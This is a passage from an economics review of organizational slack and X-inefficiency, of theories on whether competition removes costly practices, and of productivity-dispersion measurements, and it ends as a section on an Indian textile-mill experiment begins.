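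A firm with plenty of slack therefore rarely searches for savings, because it rarely misses a target. Suzuki (2013) argues in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* that such a firm will make fewer small improvements to what it already does. The restaurant managers in Georgia and Alabama behaved much as this theory predicts, finding more savings after each wage increase.

Leibenstein's inert area also has a threshold, but it depends on how much each person dislikes change, which is hard to observe. Cyert and March's theory is easier to test because firms often write down their profit or sales targets, though the targets that matter most to managers may not be the written ones. A researcher can check whether a firm starts cutting costs when it falls below a written target.

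Slack also funds a different kind of search, which researchers call slack search. A department with money to spare can try ideas that solve no immediate problem and that a tight budget would rule out. Cyert and March thought such projects go ahead when one part of the firm strongly supports them, even if nobody can show that they will be profitable.

Slack may make firms less inclined to copy each other. Suzuki reports a 1991 study by Smith and co-authors in which firms with more uncommitted resources were less likely to imitate when they responded to a competitor. A firm with slack might therefore keep a costly practice after its rivals have dropped theirs. This evidence is indirect, because responding to a competitor's move isn't the same as copying its cost cuts.

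### Slack compared with lost output

Slack is a payment to somebody and may serve a purpose, whereas X-inefficiency is lost output. Both can raise a firm's actual cost, so a study that measures only total cost will conflate them. Three cases help separate them.

An overpaid supplier is a clear example of slack without lost output. Suppose a firm pays 12 for a part that the supplier would sell for 10. The supplier receives a slack payment of 2, and the firm makes as many products as it would at the lower price. But each part costs the firm 2 more than it costs a rival that pays 10. The firm may get something in return, perhaps priority access to the supplier's stock during a shortage. If the supplier would actually refuse any price below 11.50, only 0.50 of the payment is slack.

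An idle machine is closer to the opposite case. If the firm bought it for an order that never came, it produces nothing and nobody gains from it, so it is lost output without a payment, at least under the 1963 definition. But the production manager may have agreed to tight delivery dates only on condition that he had a spare machine. Sigerstad suggests that such a reserve is in effect a payment to the person who bargained for it.

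The economist Edith Penrose took a more hopeful view of idle resources. In 1959 she wrote that a firm's existing resources had many possible uses it had not yet tried. *A Behavioral Resource-Based View of the Firm* combines her work with Cyert and March's and examines how conflict inside a firm affects how it uses its slack. For example, a spare machine might lead to a new product, or to a long dispute between two departments over who gets it.

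An engineer's spare time can be a waste, or it can save the firm more than it costs. Suppose an engineer earns 100,000 a year, would leave for any less, and has routine work that fills half her time. The firm isn't overpaying her, but it spends 50,000 a year on hours that produce nothing, and her colleagues have an easier life because she is around to help. If the factory has two breakdowns a year, and each costs 40,000 less when an engineer is free to deal with it at once, her spare time saves 80,000 a year, which is 30,000 more than it costs.

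With one breakdown a year, her spare time saves the firm 40,000, which is 10,000 less than it costs. Her manager can't tell from the accounts for a single year with few breakdowns whether the spare time pays for itself, and the same is true of reviewers who prevent a rare accident.

### Types of slack and how researchers measure them

Writers discussed slack for years without measuring it, as Bourgeois complained in *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981). He proposed several measures, including one that researchers could calculate from published financial data. He defined slack as a cushion of actual or potential resources that lets an organization adapt successfully to pressure. This is riskier than the 1963 definition because it counts resources as slack only if they help a firm adapt, so no study using it could find that slack does harm.

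Most researchers now classify slack by how easily managers can put it to another use. Unabsorbed slack is money the firm has not committed, such as cash or securities it can sell quickly. Absorbed slack is excess cost that is already part of how the firm runs. Suzuki's examples are excess inventory, excess machine capacity and indirect staff, who don't work directly on the product. Reviewers of an AI system's output would count as absorbed slack if they cost the firm more than they bring in. Some researchers add potential slack, which is money the firm could still borrow.

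Human-resource slack is staff time and skills beyond what the current work requires, as with the spare engineer. Most of it is absorbed slack, but unlike inventory, people can take on new work, object to their own removal or leave for a competitor.

| Type | Common measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unabsorbed | Cash and securities relative to short-term debts | Cash that the firm needs for next month's tax bill |
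| Potential | Debt relative to the owners' capital, where less debt means more slack | Lenders who refuse to lend in a bad year |
| Absorbed | Overheads or inventory as a share of sales | Overheads that the firm can't do without |
| Human-resource | Employees per unit of sales, compared with the industry | Work that rivals have moved to outside contractors |

Ratios of overheads to sales are the weakest of these measures for judging excess cost. Two firms may both spend 20% of sales on overheads, one on a laboratory that its products depend on and the other on people with little to do. The ratio can also rise just because sales fall. If sales drop from 100 to 80 and overheads stay at 20, it rises from 20% to 25%, and a researcher would record more slack when the firm has less money to spare.

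Some slack payments don't appear in the usual ratios. Overpayments to a supplier are included in the cost of materials rather than in overheads, and a low price to customers shows up only as lower revenue. To find these payments, a researcher would need to know what the supplier or the customer would have accepted, and company accounts don't record that.

Absorbed slack is the type that most resembles X-inefficiency, as Wiseman and Catanach wrote in a 1997 article that Suzuki quotes. Researchers disagree on how easily a firm can recover it. Bourgeois and Singh called it "recoverable" in 1983, while Suzuki considers turning uncommitted money into absorbed slack essentially irreversible. Both may be right, because a firm can stop paying an unnecessary assistant but doesn't get back the salary it has already paid him. Dismissing him may also cost money.

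### Slack at the owners' expense

Cyert and March treated the owners as one group among several in the coalition. Agency theory, which studies the conflict between owners and the managers who act for them, instead holds that the money left after the firm has paid everyone else what it owes belongs to the owners. In this view, any slack that goes to managers or staff comes at the owners' expense. Suzuki lists the usual complaints: comfortable offices, excessive pay, and purchases of unrelated businesses that expand what a manager controls without making the firm more valuable.

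According to the theory, owners have trouble stopping this, especially once the slack is absorbed. Owners can see 50 million in a bank account and ask why the firm doesn't pay it out, but it is much harder to see that a department of 200 people could do its work with 170. Even the head of the department may not know. Budgets and audits check whether managers spent money on the purposes they stated, so they can miss spending on purposes the firm doesn't need.

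Agency theorists also expect slack to make managers too cautious. A shareholder with money in 50 companies loses little if one fails, but a manager has only one job and one reputation, so he prefers safer projects. Slack lets him keep choosing them.

Suzuki finds two weaknesses in this account. Managers who want a good reputation have a reason to serve the owners even when nobody is checking. And owners don't necessarily know better than managers how to run the firm. An owner who insists on cutting every spare employee might cut the engineer who saves 80,000 a year.

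Some slack exists because owners can't remove it without losing something else. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* shows this with a mathematical model of a firm whose members have private information and their own objectives. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a project will bring in 100 and cost 60, 75 or 90, each equally likely, and only its manager knows which. Headquarters must set the budget in advance. The manager spends any money left over on making his life easier, but if the budget is less than the cost, the project doesn't go ahead.

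| Budget | When the project goes ahead | Profit when it does | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Only if it costs 60 | 40 | 13.3 |
| 75 | If it costs 60 or 75 | 25 | 16.7 |
| 90 | Always | 10 | 10 |

Headquarters does best with a budget of 75. If the project costs 60, the manager gets 15 of slack. If it costs 90, the firm gives up a project that would have earned 10. Headquarters made the best choice it could with what it knew, though an outsider could afterwards point to waste in the first case and a missed opportunity in the second. The example fits Stigler's point that knowledge costs money.

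The slack in this example can survive competition if headquarters at rival firms are equally ignorant of the true cost, because the firms then carry similar slack and none is at a disadvantage. Competition threatens this slack when one firm finds a cheaper way to learn the true cost.

Slack can also reduce conflict among managers. In their 1983 study, Bourgeois and Singh found less political behaviour in top management teams when a firm's absorbed slack had increased, while uncommitted money made no difference. Suzuki takes this to mean that firms spend absorbed slack on benefits that settle quarrels. Agency theorists would call such benefits waste. Whether owners lose depends on what the quarrels would have cost them, and we can't tell that from the study.

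### Whether slack helps a firm

In the best-known study of slack, *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) collected data on 264 departments of two multinational companies. They found an inverse U-shaped relationship, with innovation highest at a moderate level of slack. Departments with too little slack lacked the resources for experiments that might fail, while too much slack allowed complacency and lax control over projects.

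In a later article, Nohria and Gulati (1997) concluded that an intermediate level of slack is best in any organization. Surveys in two companies are thin evidence for such a general claim. The conclusion is also of little practical help to managers, because "intermediate" could mean almost any amount until someone measures which level is best. And innovation may produce slack, rather than the reverse, if a department that innovates successfully receives a bigger budget as a reward.

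Other studies have found conflicting results. Suzuki's review cites some in which slack goes with more innovation or risk-taking, some in which it goes with less, and some in which the relation curves in one direction or the other. Results for performance are also mixed. *Organizational slack*, which uses financial data on 529 high-tech companies in Taiwan from 1997 to 2005, reports a U-shaped relation between slack and performance, in which firms with a moderate amount of slack did worst under some circumstances. The relation also varied with a firm's strategy. Innovation and performance are different outcomes, so this doesn't directly contradict Nohria and Gulati, but it is evidence against a single best amount of slack for every firm.

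Suzuki suggests the results conflict because researchers combine different things. He expects uncommitted money to help a firm explore new fields, because managers can spend it on anything. He expects absorbed slack to discourage small improvements to existing work, because it protects people from the consequences of poor results. He draws these predictions from earlier studies and doesn't test them himself.

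Market conditions may also matter. Bradley, Shepherd and Wiklund, in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments*, followed 951 new manufacturing firms over nine years. They studied financial slack, the money a firm has available for other uses, and accounted for other forms of slack separately. The link between financial slack and profit was most positive in markets that were both stable (changing little) and hostile (offering poor growth), although one might expect spare money to be most useful in growing, fast-changing markets, where there are many opportunities to spend it.

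Bradley and colleagues give two reasons for this. Investors who fund young companies prefer fast-moving fields such as biotechnology, so a new firm in a slow-moving industry has to rely on its own cash. Stable markets also offer few obvious gaps to fill, because people already know what things are worth. A firm there has to create its own opportunities by combining machines, skills and materials in ways its competitors haven't thought of, which takes time and money.

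The result suggests that slack can be most valuable where competition for limited resources is harsh. But it applies to cash in young firms, and cash is the form of slack managers can redirect most easily. An established firm with little cash and a large head office also has slack, but it would have to cut jobs or sell property to use that slack for anything new.

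## Whether competition must remove excess cost: the theoretical arguments

Leibenstein, Cyert and March described firms that settle for less than the best they could do. Many economists replied that it hardly matters what managers settle for, because competition determines which firms survive. If firms with excess costs lose money and close, the survivors will look as though their managers had kept costs as low as possible. This is the main theoretical reason to expect that a costly practice can't survive.

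### Survival without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, questioned the usual assumption that firms maximize profit. A manager who can't foresee the future can't do this, because each choice could lead to a range of results. If a safe project might earn between 4 and 6, and a risky one might lose 10 or earn 25, neither is "the maximum". Alchian therefore looked at firms' results instead of their managers' intentions, and argued that firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses.

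He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, although none of the drivers knew about the petrol. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where the traffic will be. In the same way, when wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour for each machine now have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive. The industry ends up using less labour, even though every businessman may tell a researcher that he hasn't changed his workforce.

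Alchian argues that to survive, a firm must make a profit, but not the largest possible profit, and must do better than its actual competitors, not perfect ones. He compares this to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." If every firm in an industry has excess costs of 15 per unit, his argument gives no reason to expect competition to remove them.

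Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953: firms behave as if they maximized their expected returns and knew everything they needed to do so. He argued that a business that acts this way, whether by calculation, habit or luck, earns the money to expand. Other businesses lose resources and can continue only if outsiders keep supplying more. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* notes that Alchian expected selection to produce only relatively better firms, while Friedman expected it to produce firms that behave as if they maximized.

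If Friedman was right, a practice that costs 3 per unit and earns nothing cannot survive competition, but if only Alchian was right, it can last until a rival appears that does without it and is otherwise at least as good.

Alchian also warned that long survival proves little about a firm. In an example he borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A firm that has kept a costly practice for a century may likewise have been lucky, and we can't judge how lucky without knowing how many similar firms failed.

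### What selection needs in order to work

Friedman's essay became a standard defence of the assumption that firms maximize profit. Winter (1964) later criticized it in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asking when selection would actually favour firms that maximize. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, points out that this critique is much less well known than the essay. Applied to costs, Winter's question leads to three conditions: low-cost firms have to exist, expand, and keep the habits that made their costs low.

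Competition can select only among the methods that firms have tried, so an industry may never find its cheapest one. Alchian doubted that trial and error would lead firms to it. He compared a manager to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. A firm that improves step by step can similarly get stuck if switching to a better method would at first make it perform worse.

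This condition is easier to meet when the low-cost method is to leave something out. Running a factory as well as the best manager in the industry takes skill, but a firm can stop paying for a weekly inspection without learning anything new. One firm that never had the inspection, or that decides to risk going without it, is enough to meet the condition.

Low-cost firms also have to grow. They can pay for growth out of their profits or attract investors, but the owners of a small, efficient firm may prefer to spend the profits on themselves, and investors may put their money into a wasteful firm with a persuasive pitch. An efficient firm can also expand by buying a wasteful one, but the wasteful firm's shareholders may hold out for a higher price. Suppose its shares are worth 50 and would be worth 80 under better management. A small shareholder who expects the purchase to succeed would rather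 keep his shares than sell them for 60. If all the shareholders think this way, the buyer has to pay about 80 and gains nothing from the improvement.

Even when low-cost firms do grow, the process can be slow. Suppose a market is split equally between two groups of firms that reinvest all their profits. Firms without a certain practice grow by 10% a year, and firms with it grow by 8%. After 38 years, the group with the practice is half as large as the other and still has a third of the market. If the practice is so expensive that the firms with it don't grow at all, their share falls to a third in a little over seven years.

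The habits condition is the one most likely to fail. Suppose an industry has ten firms, and each year luck gives five of them a cost of 90 and the other five a cost of 100. The lucky firms make more money and expand, but the next year about half of them have a cost of 100. The industry's average cost stays at about 95 however much business the high-cost firms lose, because the lucky firms' low costs don't last. Real firms have more stable habits, but success can change them. In Cyert and March's theory, firms spend much of their extra income in good years, so a firm that grew because it was thrifty may not stay thrifty.

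Organizations and Markets' *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007) asks whether selection is fast and precise enough to make surviving firms even approximately efficient when their environment keeps changing. It also asks what happens if imitators copy an efficient firm's method so quickly that the firm that found it doesn't survive. Low costs would then still spread through the industry, but by imitation rather than selection.

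General inefficiency can persist when any of these conditions fails. A practice that firms can drop at will is less protected from competition, because a firm can go without it year after year with no effort, even after growing to ten times its size.

### Good firms with costly practices

Selection depends on a firm's total cost, or what Alchian called its "aggregate position", so an airline that pays unusually little for fuel could afford a staff canteen that loses money. Selection would favour this airline over a rival with neither the cheap fuel nor the canteen, and the canteen would spread as the airline grew.

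An airline with cheap fuel contracts can keep a costly canteen until a competitor gets equally cheap fuel and doesn't run a canteen. How long this takes depends on how easily others can copy the fuel contracts. If only this airline can get them, perhaps because of where it is based, it can keep its canteen indefinitely.

Imitation can even help a costly practice spread. Alchian thought that managers who don't know what makes a firm successful will copy whatever the successful firms have in common, and he used this to explain conventional markups and "proper" advertising policies. If the three most profitable airlines all have canteens, others may open them too. Copying also reduces a manager's risk of blame, because departing from a common rule becomes "inexcusable" if it goes wrong. So imitation protects a practice that the leading firms share, but works against it once one of them drops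 the practice and continues to do well.

### How large a handicap a firm can carry

The tolerable handicap in the example at the start assumed a fixed price. But the price itself depends on how many rivals there are, and the Cournot model, in which firms choose quantities, can show how. Let the price be

P = a − Q

where Q is the total output of n firms selling an identical product. All but one of them have a unit cost of c. The remaining firm has a costly practice and a unit cost of c + h, so h is its cost handicap. There are no fixed costs.

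When a firm makes one more unit, it earns its margin, the price minus its unit cost. But the price also falls by 1 on everything it already sells. It therefore stops expanding when its output equals its margin. If each rival makes r and the firm with the practice makes q, then

r = P − c

q = P − c − h = r − h

Total output is (n − 1)r + q, which equals nr − h. Putting this into the demand equation gives P = a − nr + h, and since P is also c + r,

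r = (a − c + h) / (n + 1)

q = (a − c − nh) / (n + 1)

The firm sells something only if q is above zero, which requires

h < (a − c) / n

With a = 200 and c = 100, the limit is 50 when there are 2 firms, 10 when there are 10 and 2 when there are 50. If the firm with the practice left the market, the other firms would charge c + (a − c)/n, which is 110 when there are 10 firms in all. The firm can undercut that price at a profit only if its unit cost is below 110, so the practice must add less than 10 to the cost of each unit.

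A firm loses most of its profit well before its handicap reaches the limit. With 10 firms and a handicap of 5, half the limit, the firm sells half as much as it would without the practice and earns half the margin on each unit, so its profit falls by three-quarters. Owners who could invest elsewhere, or a manager whose bonus depends on sales, might then give up the practice even though the firm could survive with it.

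In this model, the limit depends on how many rivals do without the practice. If several firms have the practice at the same extra cost per unit and k others don't have it, the limit is (a − c)/(k + 1). In a market of 10 firms, the limit is 10 if only one firm has the practice, 20 if six do, and 100 if all do. A practice that every firm could keep can therefore become too costly for the remaining firms once enough others drop it. A practice that costs 15 per unit is well within the limit when all 10 firms have it, and just within it when five have dropped it. When a sixth firm drops it, the limit falls to 14.3, and the remaining four must drop it too or stop selling.

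Fixed costs, such as rent, make the limit tighter. Since output equals margin, a firm's profit before fixed costs is q². If it has to pay a fixed cost of F in each period, q has to be at least √F, and the largest handicap it can carry is

h = (a − c − (n + 1)√F) / n

For F = 25 and 10 firms, this is 4.5 instead of 10. The market can support at most 19 such firms, and with 19 the tolerable handicap is zero. So if new firms keep entering until there is no profit left, no firm can carry even a small handicap that its rivals don't share. A firm that has already paid for its building and machines can stay open longer, since closing wouldn't recover that money. The limit applies to it in full only when they wear out and it has to decide whether to replace them.

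A firm can spend more on a practice if its cost is fixed. With 10 firms and F = 25, a firm can spend up to about 58 per period on a fixed cost such as an annual audit. If it instead pays for a check on every unit, it can spend at most 22.5 in total, because the check makes each sale less profitable and the firm sells less.

Differences between products loosen the limit. Suppose that when a rival sells one more unit, the price of the firm's own product falls by g instead of by 1. If g is 1, the products are identical, and if g is 0, each firm has a market to itself. The limit without fixed costs is then

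h < (a − c)(2 − g) / (2 + g(n − 2))

The table uses a = 200 and c = 100 throughout.

| Number of firms | Identical products, no fixed costs | Identical products, fixed cost of 25 | Different products (g = 0.5), no fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 42.5 | 75 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 25 |
| 50 | 2 | Too many firms for the market | 5.8 |

All these limits assume that firms choose quantities. If firms instead set prices, sell identical products and can each serve the whole market, two rivals with a unit cost of 100 will undercut each other until the price is 100. A third firm with even slightly higher costs then sells nothing. The quantity model fits better in industries where firms have to build capacity in advance, such as cement or steel, than in those where a seller can quickly take on any number of customers.

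Market power can also weaken the link between profit and survival. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm can gain on its rivals by giving up profit if this hurts them more. In the model with two firms and no handicap, each firm makes 33.3 units and earns 1,111. If one raises its output to 50, the price falls from 133.3 to 116.7, and that firm earns 833 while its rival earns 556. If the market removes whichever firm earns less, the firm that gave up profit survives.

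Schaffer's spiteful firm is an exception to Friedman's claim, but it does little to show that a firm with a costly practice can survive. A firm with higher unit costs produces less, which raises the price and increases its rivals' profits while its own fall. Schaffer's firm survives by hurting its rivals, not by helping them.

### Whether competition makes managers work harder

Competition might also remove excess cost without closing any firm, by changing what managers do. Economists have had trouble proving this. A manager who takes it easy costs a monopoly's owners money too, so they have as much reason to stop him as a competitive firm's owners do. If they can't stop him, a theory has to explain how competition would.

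One explanation is that rivals give owners something to compare their manager with. *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor* (Farrell 2001, written in 1983) gives a numerical example in which a monopoly loses a lot of efficiency because it can't set up a contest between top managers. Suppose a monopoly's costs rise by 10%. Its owners can't easily tell whether the manager was careless or materials became more expensive. If the firm had three similar rivals whose costs rose by only 2%, carelessness would be the more likely explanation.

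Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, found that competition could discipline managers even if owners never make such comparisons. His model has many firms, some run by their owners and others by hired managers. The firms' costs partly move together, as when the price of steel falls for everybody. A hired manager sees his firm's costs before he decides how hard to work, while the owners see only the profit. Hart makes the unusual assumption that the manager needs a certain minimum income and places no value on money beyond it, so he works just hard enough to reach the profit that secures his pay.

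In an invented example, the price is 100, the firm's cost is 90, and the manager has to deliver a profit of 10 per unit. Cheaper steel then makes a cost of 80 possible. If only his firm benefits, the price stays at 100, and he can relax and let the cost rise back to 90 without the owners noticing, because they still get their 10. If every firm benefits, the owner-run firms expand and the price drops, say to 92. He then has to keep the cost down to 82 to deliver the same profit, so he can waste only 2 per unit instead of 10.

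Average slack is therefore lower in Hart's competitive market than in a monopoly run by a hired manager. The mechanism depends on profit-maximizing firms, whose expansion lowers the price. It also works only for savings that firms share. If a manager finds a saving that nobody else knows about, the price doesn't fall, and he can keep the benefit.

Hart's result depends heavily on the manager's preferences. Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, assumed instead that managers still value extra pay above the minimum, and showed that competition can then increase slack. Since such a small change reversed the result, he concluded that economists did not yet understand how competition affects incentives.

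Pay could have this effect if, for example, a manager receives 10% of the profit and would need at least 400 to make up for the effort of cutting waste. If the effort saves 5 per unit, he earns 0.50 more on each unit sold. When the firm sells 1,000 units, he gets 500, so he makes the effort. If competition reduces sales to 700 units, he would get only 350, so he leaves the waste alone. The owners could offer him a larger share, but the saving is now worth less to them as well.

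Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, modeled two opposing effects of competition on managerial effort. More competition makes a firm more likely to close, so a manager who fears for his job works harder to prevent it. But competition also lowers profits, which may make it less attractive for owners to induce high effort, so the total effect can go either way. Schmidt identified natural circumstances in which competition always reduces slack, and also gave an example in which effort rises as the first competitors enter a monopolist's market and falls when competition becomes too intense.

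The table below uses the quantity model to illustrate this pattern. Effort lowers one firm's unit cost from 100 to 95, and the extra profit comes from the equations above. The other numbers are invented. The effort is as bad for the manager as losing 260, and losing his job would cost him 300. The bonus he needs is 260 minus what the effort is worth to him as protection for his job. For simplicity, the owners consider only the extra profit, not their own losses if the firm closed.

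| Number of firms | Extra profit from the effort | Fall in the risk of closure | Bonus the manager needs | Do the owners pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0% | 260 | No |
| 2 | 233 | 20% | 200 | Yes |
| 5 | 156 | 40% | 140 | Yes |
| 10 | 103 | 50% | 110 | No |

With 2 or 5 firms, the manager fears closure enough that a small bonus will get him to cut costs, and the saving covers it. With 10 firms the bonus needed is even smaller, but each firm is so small that the saving no longer covers it. The waste of 5 per unit then continues, though only if rivals don't remove theirs. The most waste a firm could bear alone is 10 per unit, or 4.5 with the fixed cost of 25, so with that fixed cost a firm still wasting 5 would be in serious trouble if the others cut their costs.

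Later work also casts doubt on the idea that rivals always make a manager easier to judge. Golan, Parlour and Rajan (2015), in *Competition, managerial slack, and corporate governance*, model firms whose results reveal less about the manager's behaviour when competition is stronger, which makes effort more expensive to induce. This could happen if competition makes a firm's sales depend more on its rivals' actions that month. Their argument and Farrell's can both hold, because a competitor whose costs move with the firm's own gives owners a useful comparison, while one that launches surprise promotions mainly adds noise. Golan and colleagues also find that slack and firm value can rise together, so a researcher who uses firm value to detect slack may be misled.

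### Slack that grows with profit

In all these models, someone inside the firm weighs the benefits of effort against its drawbacks. The game theorist Reinhard Selten took a simpler approach, closer to Cyert and March's, in *Elementary Theory of Slack-ridden Imperfect Competition* (1986). He complained that textbooks and formal models of competition almost ignored slack, even though studies had shown how important it was. His theory assumes that slack grows for as long as a firm makes a profit, without anyone having to choose it, because people in a profitable firm keep finding things to spend money on.

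If slack stops growing only when profit reaches zero, the amount of slack depends on how much profit the market would otherwise allow. The quantity model gives a rough idea, with a = 200, a minimum cost of 100 and a fixed cost of 400 for each firm. Let every firm have the same slack s per unit. Profit is zero when

(a − c − s) / (n + 1) = √F

so s = 100 − 20(n + 1).

| Number of firms | Slack per unit | Price with slack | Price if every firm had no slack |
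|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 180 | 150 |
| 2 | 40 | 160 | 133.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 140 | 125 |
| 4 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

In this model, more competition always reduces slack, whereas in Scharfstein's and Schmidt's models it can increase it. The market has room for only four firms, and the last of the slack disappears when the fourth enters. Slack also raises the price customers pay, because it adds to the cost of every unit. A monopolist would charge 150 with no slack but charges 180 with slack of 60.

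If firms spent the same profits on a grand head office instead, the price would stay at the level in the last column.

The rule that slack grows while profits are positive doesn't account for attentive owners. Suppose one of two firms gets such an owner and cuts its unit cost from 140 to 100. Its rival, still at 140, then sells only 6.7 units instead of 20 and can't cover its fixed cost. To break even, the rival has to cut its own unit cost to 120, which halves its slack. In Leibenstein's cost model, each firm also responds to the costs of the others, but here the pressure comes through the price and the rival can't ignore it.

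Firms like those in Selten's model have large excess costs but no profit, so they have to pay for a new practice by cutting something else. In the market with two firms, each starts with slack of 40 per unit. After the attentive owner cuts costs at one firm, the other has only 20 per unit left, which has to cover a reviewer costing 3 per unit as well as everything else people there are used to.

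## How much excess cost firms carry: the measurements

The slack of 40 per unit in Selten's market came from invented numbers. Excess cost is harder to measure in real firms because their accounts don't show their minimum cost, so researchers compare firms with each other. Some estimate how far each firm falls short of the best performers. Others measure how widely productivity varies among plants in the same industry.

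### Distance from the best performers

Data envelopment analysis compares each firm with other firms or mixtures of them. Suppose three plants each pack 100 crates a day. Plant A uses 10 workers and 4 machines, plant B uses 4 workers and 10 machines, and plant C uses 10 of each. Half of A combined with half of B would pack 100 crates with 7 workers and 7 machines. Plant C could therefore pack its 100 crates with 70% of its inputs, so its efficiency score is 0.7.

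With many firms, a computer searches for the best mixture. For a firm with inputs x₀ and output y₀, it chooses weights λ on the observed firms, none of them negative, that make the score θ as small as possible while meeting two conditions:

Σλᵢxᵢ ≤ θx₀

Σλᵢyᵢ ≥ y₀

The mixture must produce at least as much as the firm does, using no more than the fraction θ of each of the firm's inputs. Leibenstein applied this method to his own theory late in his career, in *Empirical Estimation and Partitioning of X-Inefficiency* (Leibenstein and Maital, 1992).

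The method needs no assumption about how inputs turn into output, but it treats the data as exact. If plant A reported 10 workers by mistake and really has 13, the best mixture with the correct figure uses 7.6 workers and 7.6 machines instead of 7 of each. Plant C's measured excess then falls from 30% to 24%, although nothing about plant C has changed.

Stochastic frontier analysis allows for such errors. The researcher first chooses a formula for the lowest cost of producing a given output at given input prices, and then estimates

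log of actual cost = log of lowest cost + v + u

Here v is noise, such as bad weather or a misreported figure, which can raise or lower a firm's recorded cost, while u is inefficiency, which can only raise it. Suppose firms of a certain size spend about 100. If their costs are scattered evenly between 90 and 110, the researcher attributes the differences to noise. If most of them spend between 98 and 102 but a few spend up to 130, the researcher attributes most of that lopsided tail to inefficiency.

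The estimate assumes that random noise is distributed symmetrically and inefficiency asymmetrically. A bank that employs more cashiers to prevent queues will have high costs for the number of accounts it serves. Unless the data include waiting times, the estimate counts the cost of this better service as inefficiency.

The average shortfall of about 20% that Frantz reported came from frontier studies. A firm that makes 80 units from inputs that could have made 100 has a unit cost 25% above the frontier, so a fifth of its spending is excess. The example firm at the start, with an actual cost of 95 and a minimum of 80, would have an efficiency score of about 84% (80/95).

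Frontier methods also can't detect waste that all the firms share. In Leibenstein's model, where every firm settles 20 above its minimum cost, data envelopment analysis would give every firm a perfect score.

### The spread of productivity within an industry

Comparing plants takes fewer assumptions about what the best firm could do. The simplest measure is output per hour worked, but a plant with more machinery gets more out of each hour without being better run. Economists therefore prefer total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. The official US statistics calculate it for each plant as

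log TFP = log Q − αₖ log K − αₗ log L − αₘ log M − αₑ log E

Q is output, K is equipment and buildings, L is hours worked, M is materials and E is energy. Each input's α is its share of total cost in the industry. If labour is 30% of cost, a plant that uses 20% more hours than another to make the same output with the same other inputs is about 5% less productive.

Syverson (2004), in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion*, measured the total factor productivity of plants in 443 US manufacturing industries, using the 1977 Census of Manufactures. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile was 1.92 times as productive as the plant at the 10th, a difference of 0.651 in log total factor productivity. The industries are quite narrow, and Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, gives saw blade manufacturing as an example.

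If both plants pay the same prices for their inputs, a ratio of 1.92 means the less productive plant's unit cost is 92% higher. In his 2011 review, Syverson specified that the two plants have the same "measured" inputs, since they may differ in ways the census doesn't record.

*Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2022) describes more recent figures, covering 1997 to 2016, from a joint project of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau.

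| Study and period | Weights on the inputs | 75th percentile compared with 25th | 90th percentile compared with 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syverson, 1977 | Average for the industry | 1.34 times | 1.92 times |
| Syverson, 1977 | Separate for each plant | 1.56 times | 2.68 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 1997–2016 | Average for the industry | 1.68 times | 2.94 times |

The first two rows use the same plants in the same year, so the choice of weights alone moves the ratio from 1.92 to 2.68. The higher ratio in the third row may not reflect an increase since 1977, because the two studies group plants differently. The official series divides manufacturing into 86 industries, compared with Syverson's 443, so each of its groups contains a wider mix of products.

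The latest official figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024), run to 2021. In the average industry that year, the plant at the 75th percentile was about 1.70 times as productive as the plant at the 25th. Weighting large plants more heavily reduces this ratio to 1.63, because much of the variation is among small plants. The weighted ratio was 1.58 in 1987, so the gap was no narrower in 2021 than it was then.

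The ratio differs a great deal between industries. In 2021, it was 1.80 for beverages and 1.31 for vehicle bodies and trailers. The beverage group includes makers of soft drinks, ice, beer, wine and spirits. A winery and an ice plant can have very different revenue per unit of input even if neither is badly run.

Productivity gaps are also larger at the top than at the bottom. Cunningham and colleagues found that the plant at the 99th percentile was about 2.4 times as productive as the one at the 90th, while the plant at the 10th percentile was only about 1.35 times as productive as the one at the 1st. This would be expected if plants below a certain productivity level close. The very best plants are also a poor standard for the rest, since some of them may have a unique product or an error in their data.

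### Why high-cost plants stay open

Syverson argues that high-cost plants survive because customers can't always switch to a cheaper supplier. Ice varies little between makers, but it is expensive to transport, so an inefficient ice plant can keep its local customers if more efficient plants are far enough away. Brands, special features and long customer relationships protect other producers in the same way.

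He built this into a model in which a new plant pays an entry cost before it learns its unit cost, then stays in business only if its unit cost is below a cutoff. When customers switch easily, low-cost plants take more of the sales, the cutoff falls, and fewer high-cost plants survive. Data from roughly 200,000 plants supported this prediction. Industries with more easily substituted products had less dispersion and a more productive median plant. His earlier study found the same pattern among local markets for ready-mixed concrete, with smaller gaps where plants and demand were denser.

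The model assumes that a plant can never change its unit cost, which Syverson describes as a deliberate simplification. A plant with a cost of 100 therefore has no excess cost, even if its competitor's cost is 60, because 100 is the best it can do. So the survival of high-cost plants doesn't show that their managers could cut costs. Finding that out requires changing how a plant is run and measuring the effect on its costs.

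### An experiment in Indian textile mills

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free management consulting to a randomly chosen group of plants at large textile firms in India and compared them with a control group. Because the choice was random, the owners' ambition or the plants' prospects can't easily explain a difference between the groups.

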